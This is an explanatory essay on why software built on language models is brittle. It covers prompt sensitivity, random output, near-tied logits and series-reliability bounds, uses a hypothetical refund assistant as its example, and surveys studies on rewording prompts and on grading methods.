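# Why software built on language models is brittle: input sensitivity, random output and the weakest part

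## LLM software and what it means for it to be brittle

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a text and produces a continuation of it, one small piece at a time. Developers build LLMs into larger software that sends the model a request, reads the text that comes back and acts on it, for instance by answering a customer or changing a record in a database. Such software is brittle when a small change that ought to make no difference turns a success into a failure. The model can give a different answer when a request is reworded without changing its meaning (prompt sensitivity), or when the identical request is sent again (stochastic output). The model is also usually one of several components that each take an input and pass on an output, so the whole system can succeed no more often than the least reliable component it needs (the weakest-link bound).

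### A refund assistant

For example, a customer might write to an online shop's customer-service assistant, "The kettle from order A173 arrived cracked, can I get my money back?" A classifier labels the message as a refund request. A retriever fetches the passage of the shop's policy on damaged goods. A language model reads the message and the policy and chooses whether to approve the refund, escalate the request to a human or deny it. If the model chooses to approve, a payment tool sends the money. Finally, a filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. The shop could instead make the assistant an agent by letting the model work in a loop, where it chooses whether to look up the order, ask the customer a question or pay, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next.

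The model reads more than the customer's message. According to Hydari and Iqbal (2026) in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial that uses a similar refund agent as its example, the input can also include instructions, the conversation so far, the policy text, the account history, the available tools and whatever live databases return. If the same message gets different answers on Monday and Tuesday, someone may have edited the policy text in between. Strictly, output is stochastic when the answer varies even though all of this input stays the same.

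### From scores to words

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With z_i for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, it reads:

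p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Each probability is proportional to exp(z_i / T), and the probabilities sum to 1. The software then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and has the model compute new logits for the longer text.

A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities in favour of the leading token, and a temperature above 1 flattens them. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, software usually treats that setting as a special case and takes the most probable token every time. This is called greedy decoding. It involves no random draw, which makes it appealing for a refund desk, but in longer texts it tends to produce repetitive prose and even endless loops, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*. Developers can't always choose the temperature.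 According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, an intermediary through which developers can reach the model, the temperature setting no longer has any effect on that model.

Since every chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, a single different token can change all the text after it. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) calls this stretch of text a cascade and measures its length from the first differing token to the end. Some texts partly return to the original wording after they diverge. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) compared 100-token texts that a model wrote greedily with and without a speed-up technique, which in exact arithmetic should leave the text unchanged. Of the 2,700 texts written with the technique, 161 differed from the originals, and two thirds of those later shared a run of eight tokens with the original again.

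Readers don't mind if a paragraph of prose goes off course like this and then recovers, but a tool call mostly can't recover. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the text the agent passes to its tools contains either "lookup_order" or "escalate_case", and a few tokens determine which one the shop's systems carry out. Once the payment tool has sent the money, it no longer matters how the text would have continued.

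### Near-ties

Suppose the next token the refund model generates is the outcome. (Real outcomes may take several tokens, but using one for each simplifies the arithmetic.) The logits are 2.0 for "approve", 1.9 for "escalate" and 0 for "deny". Their exponentials are about 7.39, 6.69 and 1, so at temperature 1 the probabilities are 49%, 44% and 7%.

| Setting | Approve | Escalate | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
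| T = 1 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| T = 0.2 | 62% | 38% | almost 0% |
| T = 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 0, customer words it differently | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the customer with the cracked kettle gets her money immediately about half the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 almost eliminates denials but leaves "escalate" at 38%. Dividing by 0.2 increases the gap between the scores for "approve" and "escalate" from 0.1 to only 0.5, and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, so "approve" is still less than twice as likely as "escalate".

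At temperature zero, the model picks "approve" every time. Then another customer writes: "Kettle, order A173, cracked on arrival. Refund please." The new wording shifts all the logits slightly. Suppose "approve" falls to 1.94 and "escalate" rises to 1.96. The model now picks "escalate" every time. Greedy decoding has removed the randomness but not the sensitivity to wording, and it has made the effect of that sensitivity larger. At temperature 1, the same shift would have lowered the share of approvals from 49% to 46%, which hardly anyone would notice.

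Stochastic output comes from repeated draws from the same probabilities, while prompt sensitivity comes from a change in those probabilities, so a remedy for one may not fix the other. In this example, though, the near-tie between "approve" and "escalate" causes both. With logits of 6, 1 and 0, "approve" would have won 99% of the draws at temperature 1, and a shift of a few hundredths in the logits would have made almost no difference.

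In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Navin Kumar R (2026) ran a small model with greedy decoding along several computing paths that should give identical text and differ only in how they round numbers. They collected 296 points where two texts first differed. At every one, the gap between the top two logits was at most 0.375, while the median gap over all positions was 3.12. This is partly to be expected, because if no logit moves by more than some amount ε, the top token cannot change where the gap is wider than 2ε. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) extends that kind of reasoning, step by step, to whole greedy texts. The measurement also shows that about 11% of positions in this one small model were vulnerable, with a gap of 0.375 or less.

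Rounding moves logits only slightly. No similar mathematical limit applies to how far rewording can move them, so the link between rewording and near-ties needs evidence. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models French test questions with apostrophes and accents removed or typing errors added. They sorted the originally correct answers by the difference in probability between the top two options. In all six models, the quarter with the smallest differences had the highest rate of correct answers turning wrong. Answers with larger differences also flipped, but at much lower rates. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points under the heavier edits, so someone looking only at the average would have seen very little change.

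*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found the same pattern when it changed the order of multiple-choice options. The answers that changed were mostly those where the two leading options had been close. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text, and found that irrelevant extra text shifted the margin between "yes" and "no" in a regular way rather than at random. The new margin was roughly a constant times the old one plus another constant, so a weak "yes" could turn into a "no" while a strong one held. If rewordings of refund requests work like that, customers who happen to write in one style could get worse treatment as a group, and averaging over their messages would not cancel the effect.

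*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports the one experiment that applied both disturbances, reruns and changed instructions, to the same items. Yorke used GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models, to compare two fixed answers to each of 500 prompts. The temperature was zero, but reruns on a shared server can still differ because rounding can depend on what else the server is processing. With unchanged instructions, a rerun changed the outcome (a win for either answer or a tie) on 43.4% of the prompts that a separate run had scored as exactly tied, and on about 5% of those with the two widest margins. New instructions that put accuracy first also tended to change outcomes where margins were smaller. The average margin was 0.69 for the prompts that changed and 1.05 for the others. These margins come from the judge's verdicts, on a scale from −2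 to 2, not from logits. They show the near-tie pattern in whole judgments, which is consistent with the pattern starting in single tokens.

### Accuracy, consistency and robustness

A single success rate doesn't show which of these faults a system has. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores several qualities separately. It draws on aviation and nuclear engineering, where certification requires repeatable behaviour as well as good average results.

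Accuracy is the share of runs that succeed. Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions have the same outcome, whether right or wrong. To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, and average the results over the tasks. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Robustness is how much of its success rate a system keeps when wording, data format or tool behaviour changes. To measure robustness to wording, they divide accuracy on rephrased requests ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription") by accuracy on the originals, and cap the result at 1.

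The table below applies these formulas to five invented versions of the refund assistant. Each version handles the same ten requests, ten times in the original wording and ten times in a new one. Eight of the ten customers deserve a refund.

| Version | Original wording, ten runs of each request | Accuracy | Consistency | Accuracy reworded | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 requests always right, 2 always wrong | 80% | 1.00 | 80% | 1.00 |
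| B | every request right in 8 runs of 10 | 80% | 0.36 | 80% | 1.00 |
| C | 8 requests always right, 2 always wrong | 80% | 1.00 | 40% | 0.50 |
| D | 2 requests always right, 8 always wrong | 20% | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 |
| E | 8 requests always right, 2 always wrong | 80% | 1.00 | 80%, but 2 other requests fail | 1.00 |

Consistency and robustness are worth having only if the program is also accurate. Version D is perfectly consistent and robust, but it is useless because it denies everybody. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* makes the same point about test items, since an item that always gets the same wrong answer never flips. Version A's row is also less reassuring than it looks, because a program that approved every refund without reading the message would have the same row.

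Versions A and B fail equally often, but the shop can do more about A. It can find out which two kinds of request go wrong and send those to its staff. With B, every customer runs the same one-in-five risk, and nobody can tell in advance who will be affected. On this measure, B is also as inconsistent as a system with 80% accuracy can be, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. At 99% accuracy, the lowest possible consistency is 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues call these qualities independent of raw capability, but that can't stay true as accuracy approaches 100%. It holds best at middling accuracy, where many agents still operate.

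Version C keeps its successes however many times the same requests are repeated, but loses half of them when the requests are reworded. Version E has the same scores as A, but rewording changes the result for four customers out of ten. Two lose the right answer and two gain it, so the ratio stays the same. Similarly, Yorke's accuracy-first instructions changed 26.9% of outcomes but lowered the average score by only half a point. That 26.9% should be compared with the 21.2% of outcomes that changed when the original instructions were rerun unchanged. An experiment that rewords each request and runs each wording only once will count random variation as sensitivity to wording.

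### Why ordinary tests are not enough

Conventional programs normally produce the same output when given the same input in the same environment. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) gives the usual exceptions as programs that do several things at once and programs that rely on outside services, and engineers have standard ways of controlling both. A test that passes therefore keeps passing until somebody changes the code or its environment, so a team can rerun its old tests after each change and take a new failure as a sign that the change broke something. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that any test of an agent may be flaky.

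Ordinary software can also fail because of a small change in its input, and one missing comma will stop many programs. But a programmer can read the rule that requires the comma and know beforehand which inputs will fail. Nobody can tell from a model's weights which phrasing of a complaint about a kettle will make "approve" less likely than "escalate".

A passed test therefore proves less for the refund assistant. A team that tries version B once on the kettle message has an 80% chance of a pass, and a 64% chance of two passes in a row. At temperature zero, version C will pass the kettle test every time, but the team learns little from this about customers who write differently. A test can also start to fail when the shop has changed nothing, since, as *Testing the Untestable* (2025) points out, model providers may update a model without announcing it. The expected output is also hard to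 write down, because Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of twenty tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, and many of them would be good replies. Testers have to check properties instead, such as whether the payment tool received the right amount.

Several kinds of evidence help show how often LLM software fails and which fault is responsible, and they suit different questions. Reliability theory gives an upper limit on how reliable a chain of components can be, given the reliability of each. In controlled experiments, researchers reword or repeat requests to a single model and keep everything else fixed, which isolates the fault but leaves out tools and customers. Tests of whole agents include the tools, but make it harder to tell which component caused a failure. Incident collections, surveys of practitioners and case reports come from real use, but mostly lack a count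 of the times nothing went wrong. Trials of remedies compare failure rates with and without a fix, such as a lower temperature, a guardrail (a check before or after the model), a retry or a vote among several runs.

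## Reliability theory: how a system depends on its weakest part

Without its final filter, the refund assistant has four components. Suppose the payment tool works correctly on 99% of requests, the classifier on 98%, the retriever on 95% and the language model on 80%, and a customer gets the right outcome only if all four work. Engineers call this a series system. A component's reliability, r_i, is the share of requests on which it works correctly, and R is that share for the whole system.

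The refund can go right only on requests that the model handles correctly, and those make up 80% of the total. So R can't be higher than 0.80, however good the other components are. The same reasoning holds for every component, which gives the weakest-link bound:

R ≤ min(r_1, r_2, …, r_n)

The bound needs no assumption about how the failures of different components relate to each other, but an exact value for R does. Suppose the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one component makes a failure of another neither more nor less likely. Out of 10,000 requests, the classifier then labels 9,800 correctly. The retriever finds the right passage for 95% of those (9,310), the model decides 80% of those correctly (7,448), and the payment tool carries out 99% of those (about 7,374). In general:

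R = r_1 · r_2 · … · r_n

The refund assistant's R is 0.737, so more than a quarter of customers get a wrong outcome, even though three of the four components work at least 95% of the time.

The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces the formula to the German V-1 missile team of the Second World War and to a theory by Eric Pieruschka. He argued that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)^n. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, credit Robert Lusser, a mathematician the team called in as a consultant. They write that the first ten missiles had all exploded on the launch pad or come down too early, despite attempts to use high-quality parts.

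According to lecture slides from Monash University, the discovery came from tests of the V-2 instead, and the product law replaced an earlier "weak link" model. The name suggests that this model equated a system's reliability with that of its weakest component. If so, it would have given 0.80 for the refund assistant. That figure is only an upper limit, and a system with several imperfect components will usually be less reliable than its weakest one.

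### Which component to improve first

The table shows what several improvements would do for the refund assistant if failures are independent.

| Improvement | R |
|---|---|
| None | 0.737 |
| Payment tool from 0.99 to 1 | 0.745 |
| Classifier from 0.98 to 1 | 0.752 |
| Retriever from 0.95 to 1 | 0.776 |
| All three of these | 0.800 |
| Model from 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.830 |

Raising the model to 0.90 does more than perfecting everything else. Even raising it to 0.87 would be slightly better than perfecting everything else.

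The derivative of the product formula shows why:

∂R/∂r_i = R / r_i

R is the same for every component, so the derivative is largest where r_i is smallest. One extra percentage point of reliability adds 0.92 points to R if it is in the model and 0.74 if it is in the payment tool. This small difference matters less than the room for improvement, which is twenty points for the model and one for the payment tool. If the shop could halve any component's failure rate for the same price, halving the model's would add 9.2 points to R and halving the payment tool's would add 0.4.

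Improving one component rarely costs the same as improving another, though. A programmer might fix the retriever in an afternoon, while the shop may have no way to improve a model that it rents from another company. Missile engineers also had to decide where to spend money. A speaker at the *6th Joint Military-Industry Guided Missile Reliability Symposium* (1960) recalled that Pieruschka had written a paper in 1955 on the "optimum allocation of funds" for reliability programmes. The weakest component is the best place to start looking, but money is best spent on whichever improvement adds most to R per dollar.

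Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, applied the same product to firms and whole economies. The O-rings of the title were components of the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of others. They malfunctioned in cold weather and the shuttle exploded. In Kremer's model, expected output is

E(y) = k^α · (q_1 · q_2 · … · q_n) · n · B

where k is capital, α sets how much capital contributes, n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. Each q_i is the share of the product's value that survives, on average, after a worker has done task i. A q of 0.95 can mean that the worker ruins one product in twenty, or that every product loses 5% of its value. The formula can therefore also cover partial failures, such as a correct refund with a confusing explanation.

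Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that a firm can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. If q falls by half in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%. Kremer's model also implies that an improvement in one task is worth more when the other tasks go well. In the refund assistant, raising the language model's reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 9.2 points to R. If the retriever worked only half the time, the same improvement would add 4.9 points. A shop with a bad retriever may therefore try an expensive new language model, see little benefit, and wrongly conclude that the old one wasn't a problem.

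Kremer's evidence consists of broad patterns in wages, firm sizes and trade, and he concedes that each may have other causes. He doesn't test whether software components fail independently, so only the algebra carries over to software.

### When failures are not independent

Høyland and Rausand note that the product law holds only "under special assumptions", and independence is the main one. Without it, R can still only lie within a certain range. The four components fail on 1%, 2%, 5% and 20% of requests, which adds up to 28%. If no two of them ever fail on the same request, 28% of requests go wrong and R is 0.72. If the other three fail only on requests where the model fails anyway, R is 0.80. In general:

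max(0, r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n − (n − 1)) ≤ R ≤ min(r_1, r_2, …, r_n)

For the refund assistant, assuming independence can therefore be wrong by about six percentage points at most. A shop could live with that.

In a long chain, the same per-step success rate can produce very different overall success rates. An agent that needs 100 steps to finish a task and gets each step right 99% of the time could finish anywhere from 0 to 99% of its tasks correctly. It finishes none if exactly one step fails in every task, and 99% if all 100 steps fail on the same 1% of tasks. People often cite figures like 0.99^100, or 36.6%, to show that small errors ruin long tasks, but that calculation assumes the steps fail independently.

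Variation in task difficulty can greatly change how many tasks an agent completes, even when the average success rate per step stays the same. Suppose each task takes 100 steps. If every step succeeds 99% of the time, the agent completes about 37% of its tasks. Now suppose 90% of the tasks are easy, with each step succeeding 99.9% of the time, and 10% are hard, with each step succeeding 90.9% of the time. The average is still 99% per step, but the agent completes about 90% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or about 81% overall.

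We have good reason to expect related failures in LLM software. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents built on the same or similar models tend to share blind spots, and that an agent typically accepts another agent's faulty output without questioning it. In one of its hypothetical examples, a forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and turns 10,500 units into 105,000. Other agents then use the wrong figure to order materials, reorganise the factory and book trucks.

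In a series system, these cascades don't necessarily lower R, because the wrong forecast had already made the task fail. But they make the failure much worse, and R doesn't measure severity. Reid and colleagues explain how such failures could arise but don't estimate how common they are, so their work gives a reason to distrust the product of the component reliabilities but doesn't provide a better estimate.

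### Decisive steps

The 37% figure is best known as an argument about tokens. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the argument goes, a text of 100 tokens is correct only 37% of the time and a long text almost never. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, who cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun as one source of this argument, object that it treats all tokens alike. They point out that models write several pages that hold together, and that later tokens often correct earlier ones. They propose a formula with two error rates:

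P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Of the n tokens in a text, k are key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, whose correctness depends on distant context or general knowledge. Key tokens have an error rate of e_key. Grammar and the surrounding words largely determine the other tokens, which have a much lower error rate, e_non. If a text of 1,000 tokens has ten key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others never fail, the text is correct about 90% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, the text would be correct about 0.004% of the time.

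How likely a long text is to go wrong depends on how fast k grows with n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, the probability of a correct text falls only as a power of n. If k grows with the square root of n, the probability falls faster, but still more slowly than exponentially. If k stops growing, because even a book depends on a limited number of decisions, the probability levels off. Arbuzov and colleagues describe the claim that k grows less than proportionally to n as a hypothesis.

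Arbuzov and colleagues' main measurement doesn't support that hypothesis very well. It comes from earlier research, which found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share stays at 9% as texts get longer, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential, only slower. With an error rate of 1% for key tokens, the probability of a correct text would be 91% at 100 tokens, 40% at 1,000 and about 0.01% at 10,000. Arbuzov and colleagues also describe the share as "small and stable", which fits a constant share better than it fits their hypothesis.

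They also cite a method that compresses a model's context by 99% while losing less than 1.5% of accuracy, and argue that this requires k to be bounded. But that result is about how much of its input a model needs, and a model that needs little of its input may still have to make many decisions in a long output.

Arbuzov and colleagues also expect e_non, the error rate on ordinary tokens, to approach zero as context builds up, but it has to do so quickly. If e_non is 1/n, a long text contains one such error on average, and the second factor of the formula stays near 37%. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark, and call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation". I think that's about right, because they give good reasons to reject the uniform error rate but don't establish which curve should replace it.

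The idea of decisive steps is still useful for agents. Looking up the same order twice wastes only a second, but an agent that pays the wrong customer has failed. If only ten of the agent's 100 steps are decisive, each with a reliability of 0.99, R lies between 0.90 and 0.99 whatever the dependence between them. Having fewer decisive steps therefore raises the worst case and makes the assumption of independence matter much less.

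It's also not obvious what counts as a step. In an example of Kremer's, a waiter's job can count as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three (order, food and bill) with a q of about 0.99 each, which multiply to about 0.97. Splitting a job into more steps on paper therefore doesn't make it less reliable, and a reliability per step means little unless the steps are the ones the agent will go through. Tests that compare agents on short and long tasks avoid part of this problem by measuring length in time, often with the simplifying assumption of a constant failure rate.

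### Redoing steps and adding fallbacks

The product formula assumes that a failed step stays failed. Software can often check a step and run it again. Suppose a check catches a share d of a step's failures, never rejects a correct result, and allows one more attempt that is independent of the earlier one. The step's reliability rises from r to

r + (1 − r) · d · r

With r at 0.99 and d at 0.9, this gives a success rate of 0.9989 per step. Over 100 independent steps, the success rate rises from 37% to 90%. The gain disappears if the model repeats its mistake or the check misses it. It also disappears if the step can't be undone, so the shop has to check the refund before the payment tool sends the money.

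Inspection can catch a mistake without repairing it. In one version of Kremer's model, workers inspect the product between stages and throw away defective items. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepares the canvas, another paints most of a figure, and Rembrandt adds the face and hands only if the work so far is acceptable. The most skilled workers end up at the later stages because mistakes there destroy more finished work. Inspection keeps Rembrandt from wasting time on a defective painting, but the canvas is still lost. Similarly, an agent that notices an error and stops has still failed to complete the task, though this is much better than sending money to the wrong person.

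The weakest-link bound applies only to components that the system needs. A component that adds the customer's first name to the reply can fail often without affecting the refund. If the model can decide a request without the policy text, a retriever that finds nothing does no harm. R can be higher than the reliability of such components.

Engineers can also add a backup deliberately. Besides the series model, NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, lists parallel systems, in which one working component is enough, systems that need some number out of n, and systems with a component on standby. Two models with a reliability of 0.80 each, in parallel and with independent failures, give

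1 − (1 − 0.80) · (1 − 0.80) = 0.96

This is higher than either model manages alone. But when the models disagree, some other component or person has to recognise which answer is right, and the system needs that component every time. The independence assumption is also more dangerous here than in a series, because correlated errors lower the reliability of a parallel system but raise that of a series system. If both models fail on exactly the same requests, the pair has a reliability of 0.80 and the backup adds nothing. Reid and colleagues describe an invented fraud-detection system with five agents based on the same model. All five miss a new kind of fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

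Suppose the shop's staff catch and correct half of the model's wrong decisions. The model and the staff together then have a reliability of 0.90, and R rises to 0.830, as it would with the better model. The bound still holds if the model and the staff count as one component, but the advice about improvements changes, because the shop gains less from a better model once its staff already catch many of the mistakes. Kremer mentions a similar case, an aircraft with a backup pilot, where skills no longer reinforce each other because the better one pilot is, the less a better second pilot adds. Filters and majority votes need a different calculation, because they can also discard right answers.

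### Formal results on chains of models

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence*, a doctoral thesis mainly about attacks on language models, Maloyan (2026) scores a component by the share of inputs on which no change within a small fixed limit alters its output. Maloyan proves that when one deterministic component passes its output to another, the chain scores at least as high as the first component. This seems to contradict the idea that longer chains are more fragile.

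If a reworded message gets the same label from the classifier, the next component receives the same input as before and so gives the same output. If the label changes, the output can still stay the same, because the next component may treat both labels alike.

Like consistency, this score measures stability, not correctness. The result also requires that the later component receives only the earlier one's output. The refund model receives the customer's message as well as the policy passage, so a change in the message's wording can affect it directly. As Maloyan notes, if the later component is stochastic, its output can also vary when its input stays the same.

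For a retriever followed by a model that reads both the query and the retrieved documents, Maloyan derives a different limit:

K_s ≤ K_docs · K_r + K_query

Each K is the largest distance an output can move per unit of change in an input. K_r measures how far the retrieved documents move when the query changes, and K_docs and K_query measure how far the answer moves when the documents or the query change. K_s is the total for the whole system. If K_r is 2, K_docs is 0.5 and K_query is 1, rewording the query can move the answer twice as far as it could if the documents stayed the same.

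The limit is hard to use because, as Maloyan concedes, researchers usually can't calculate these values for neural networks. They can estimate them from pairs of similar queries, but the sample may miss the worst pair, so the estimate is not a guarantee. When two outputs are nearly tied, changing one word can turn "approve" into "escalate". K_query is then large, and the limit gives little information about typical requests.

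Maloyan also restates the series formula for d agents in a row, each of which fails with probability V_1 under attack:

V_d = 1 − (1 − V_1)^d

With four agents and a V_1 of 0.2, the chain fails 59% of the time. The equation assumes that the agents fail independently, that all have the same failure rate, and that no agent repairs an earlier agent's error. If agents can repair errors, the equation gives an upper limit on failure. The chain also fails less often than the equation predicts if the agents tend to fail together, though with three or more agents, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to determine whether this happens. If the four agents never fail on the same request, the chain fails 80% of the time. Maloyan calls the equation a coarse upper bound and "not a universal law".

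### Where the numbers come from

Reliability theory gives limits on R and shows which improvements would help most, but someone must first supply the r_i. For a short chain, rough values are enough. If the shop knows only that its model's reliability is between 0.75 and 0.85 and that every other part's is above 0.95, it can already tell that the model is the part to work on.

Long chains require far more precise estimates of each step's reliability. A chain of 100 independent steps succeeds 37% of the time if each step has a reliability of 0.99, but only 13% of the time if each has a reliability of 0.98. A team would need many tests to tell these two reliabilities apart. Even a step that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row.

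The shop could avoid assuming independence by testing each component only on requests where all the earlier components had worked. Multiplying those reliabilities gives R exactly, even if failures are related. Testing each component separately doesn't provide these figures, and it can miss problems between components, such as a classifier that produces correct labels in a format the next component can't read.

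The model's 0.80 depends on what customers ask and how they phrase it, so even a careful measurement applies only to requests like those in the test. If the test messages were all tidy sentences with an order number, the shop still doesn't know how often the model will be right about messages like "kettle broke want money back".

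## Experiments that reword the same request

Researchers measure how much wording matters by giving one model several versions of the same task and comparing the scores. The correct answer stays the same, so a difference in scores should come from the wording. Some researchers change only separators, such as the colon after "Answer". Others reorder the options of a multiple-choice question, paraphrase the instructions or translate the task into another language.

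Most of these experiments change only the template, the fixed text that a developer puts around every question. The refund assistant's template might put "Decide whether to approve, escalate or deny this request" before the customer's message. The shop writes the template once and can test it in advance, but every customer writes a new message. Experiments on templates therefore show what could happen when the shop edits its instructions, but they are only weak evidence of what happens when customers phrase their complaints differently.

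### The early results

Sclar and colleagues (2023) built FormatSpread, which measures how much a model's scores vary when only meaningless details change, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats, according to Sadrieh (2026) in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions instead. In more than 6.5 million evaluated instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, they found that a new paraphrase could change the models' ranking as well as their scores. A developer who chose a model from a published ranking might have chosen a different one if the testers had worded their instructions differently.

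Larger models weren't clearly more consistent across prompts. Sadrieh cites Cao and colleagues (2024), who found that the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly within one family of models, from 0.133 for the version with 7 billion parameters to 0.156 for the one with 70 billion. The larger model's best and worst results were 45 points apart.

These gaps are extremes, not typical differences. The gap between the best and worst wording can only grow as researchers try more wordings, and "up to 76 points" is the largest gap found. But even a much smaller gap would matter to a shop that has to choose one wording.

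### How rigid grading creates differences

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this spread came from how researchers graded the answers. One common method, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and counts the most probable letter as the model's choice, without letting the model write an answer.

This works if the model is about to write a letter. If it is instead about to write "The correct answer is B", almost all the probability goes to "The", and the four letters share a tiny remainder. The most probable of the four may not be the one the model would have written at the end of its sentence. A template that ends in "Answer:" makes a letter the natural next token, but one of Hua and colleagues' templates asks for the sentence "I have chosen option [choice]". Changing the template can therefore change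 the score even if the model would have picked the same option.

Grading by word overlap causes a similar problem. If the expected answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", the model gets half marks.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using GPT-4o to paraphrase each benchmark's original prompts into 12 templates. Four of the models were small and open, and the newest of the seven dated from April 2025. They used greedy decoding and graded the answers twice, once with the usual rigid methods and once with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and used it to check whether the two answers matched.

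The largest difference came from Google's Gemma-2 on the science questions in the ARC-Challenge benchmark. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, the same as guessing among four options, to 90% depending on the template. With the judge, its average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points under the judge, which can't be right, because 12 values with that standard deviation can be at most about 2.5 points apart.) Two older models showed the same pattern, so the improvement didn't come from newer models being more stable.

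The rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every template and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last column comes from a check by human graders.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid grading | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
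|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

The first three rows compare the same four open models under both kinds of grading. Hua and colleagues also report higher correlations for those benchmarks, up to 0.95, but these cover all seven models, and a ranking stays stable more easily when it includes models of very different ability. On MATH, rigid grading did as well as the judge because its program recognises equivalent expressions. The problem is therefore careless matching, and using an LLM judge is only one way to fix it.

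In software, though, rigid matching can be a real fault. If the refund model writes "I would approve this" and the payment tool accepts only the word "approve", the customer gets no refund, even though a human reader would mark the decision correct. Scores from rigid grading may be a poor measure of what a model knows, but they can predict reasonably well how it will perform in a program that reads its output just as rigidly. The shop can fix this fault by improving the code that reads the output, without changing the model.

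### What better grading leaves

Three students graded a sample of the answers by hand. The sample had 50 questions per benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, and on GPQA Diamond that share was almost half. Hua and colleagues still conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

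Both can be true because the changes mostly cancel out in the average, as they did for version E of the refund assistant. Averages matter for comparing models, but a customer cares about the one answer they get.

The 27% also overstates the risk from a single edit, because each question had 12 chances to differ. Hua and colleagues' agreement scores make it possible to estimate the effect of one change. At Gemma-2's accuracy of about 90% on ARC-Challenge, switching between two randomly chosen templates would change whether its answer was right on roughly 4% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond the figure could be as high as 16%. A shop that edits its template can expect different results on a few percent of easy cases and on more of the hard ones.

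Some of these changes may not come from wording. The MATH templates also used different worked examples, and Hua and colleagues report no reruns of an unchanged template, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from random output. But SimpleQA's 88% is less reassuring because questions that a model always gets wrong count as stable.

The LLM judge could also distort the results. Random grading mistakes would make the scores vary more than the answers did, while leniency would hide variation, since a judge that accepted every answer would give every wording the same score. Hua and colleagues regraded the ARC-Challenge answers with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the spread of scores hardly changed for six of the seven models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation was 2 percentage points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them, so most of that model's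 apparent sensitivity depended on the judge.

The judge was probably not too lenient on multiple-choice questions, because it almost always agreed with the students who graded by hand. They agreed less on NarrativeQA, but the students also agreed less with each other there. Grading was easier for these judges because they were given the correct answer. Yorke's judge, which changed many verdicts when its instructions changed, had to compare two answers without being given a correct one. The finding that average scores are fairly stable is therefore more secure for questions with short, known answers than for open-ended writing, where researchers depend most on judges.

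### Do the two wordings mean the same?

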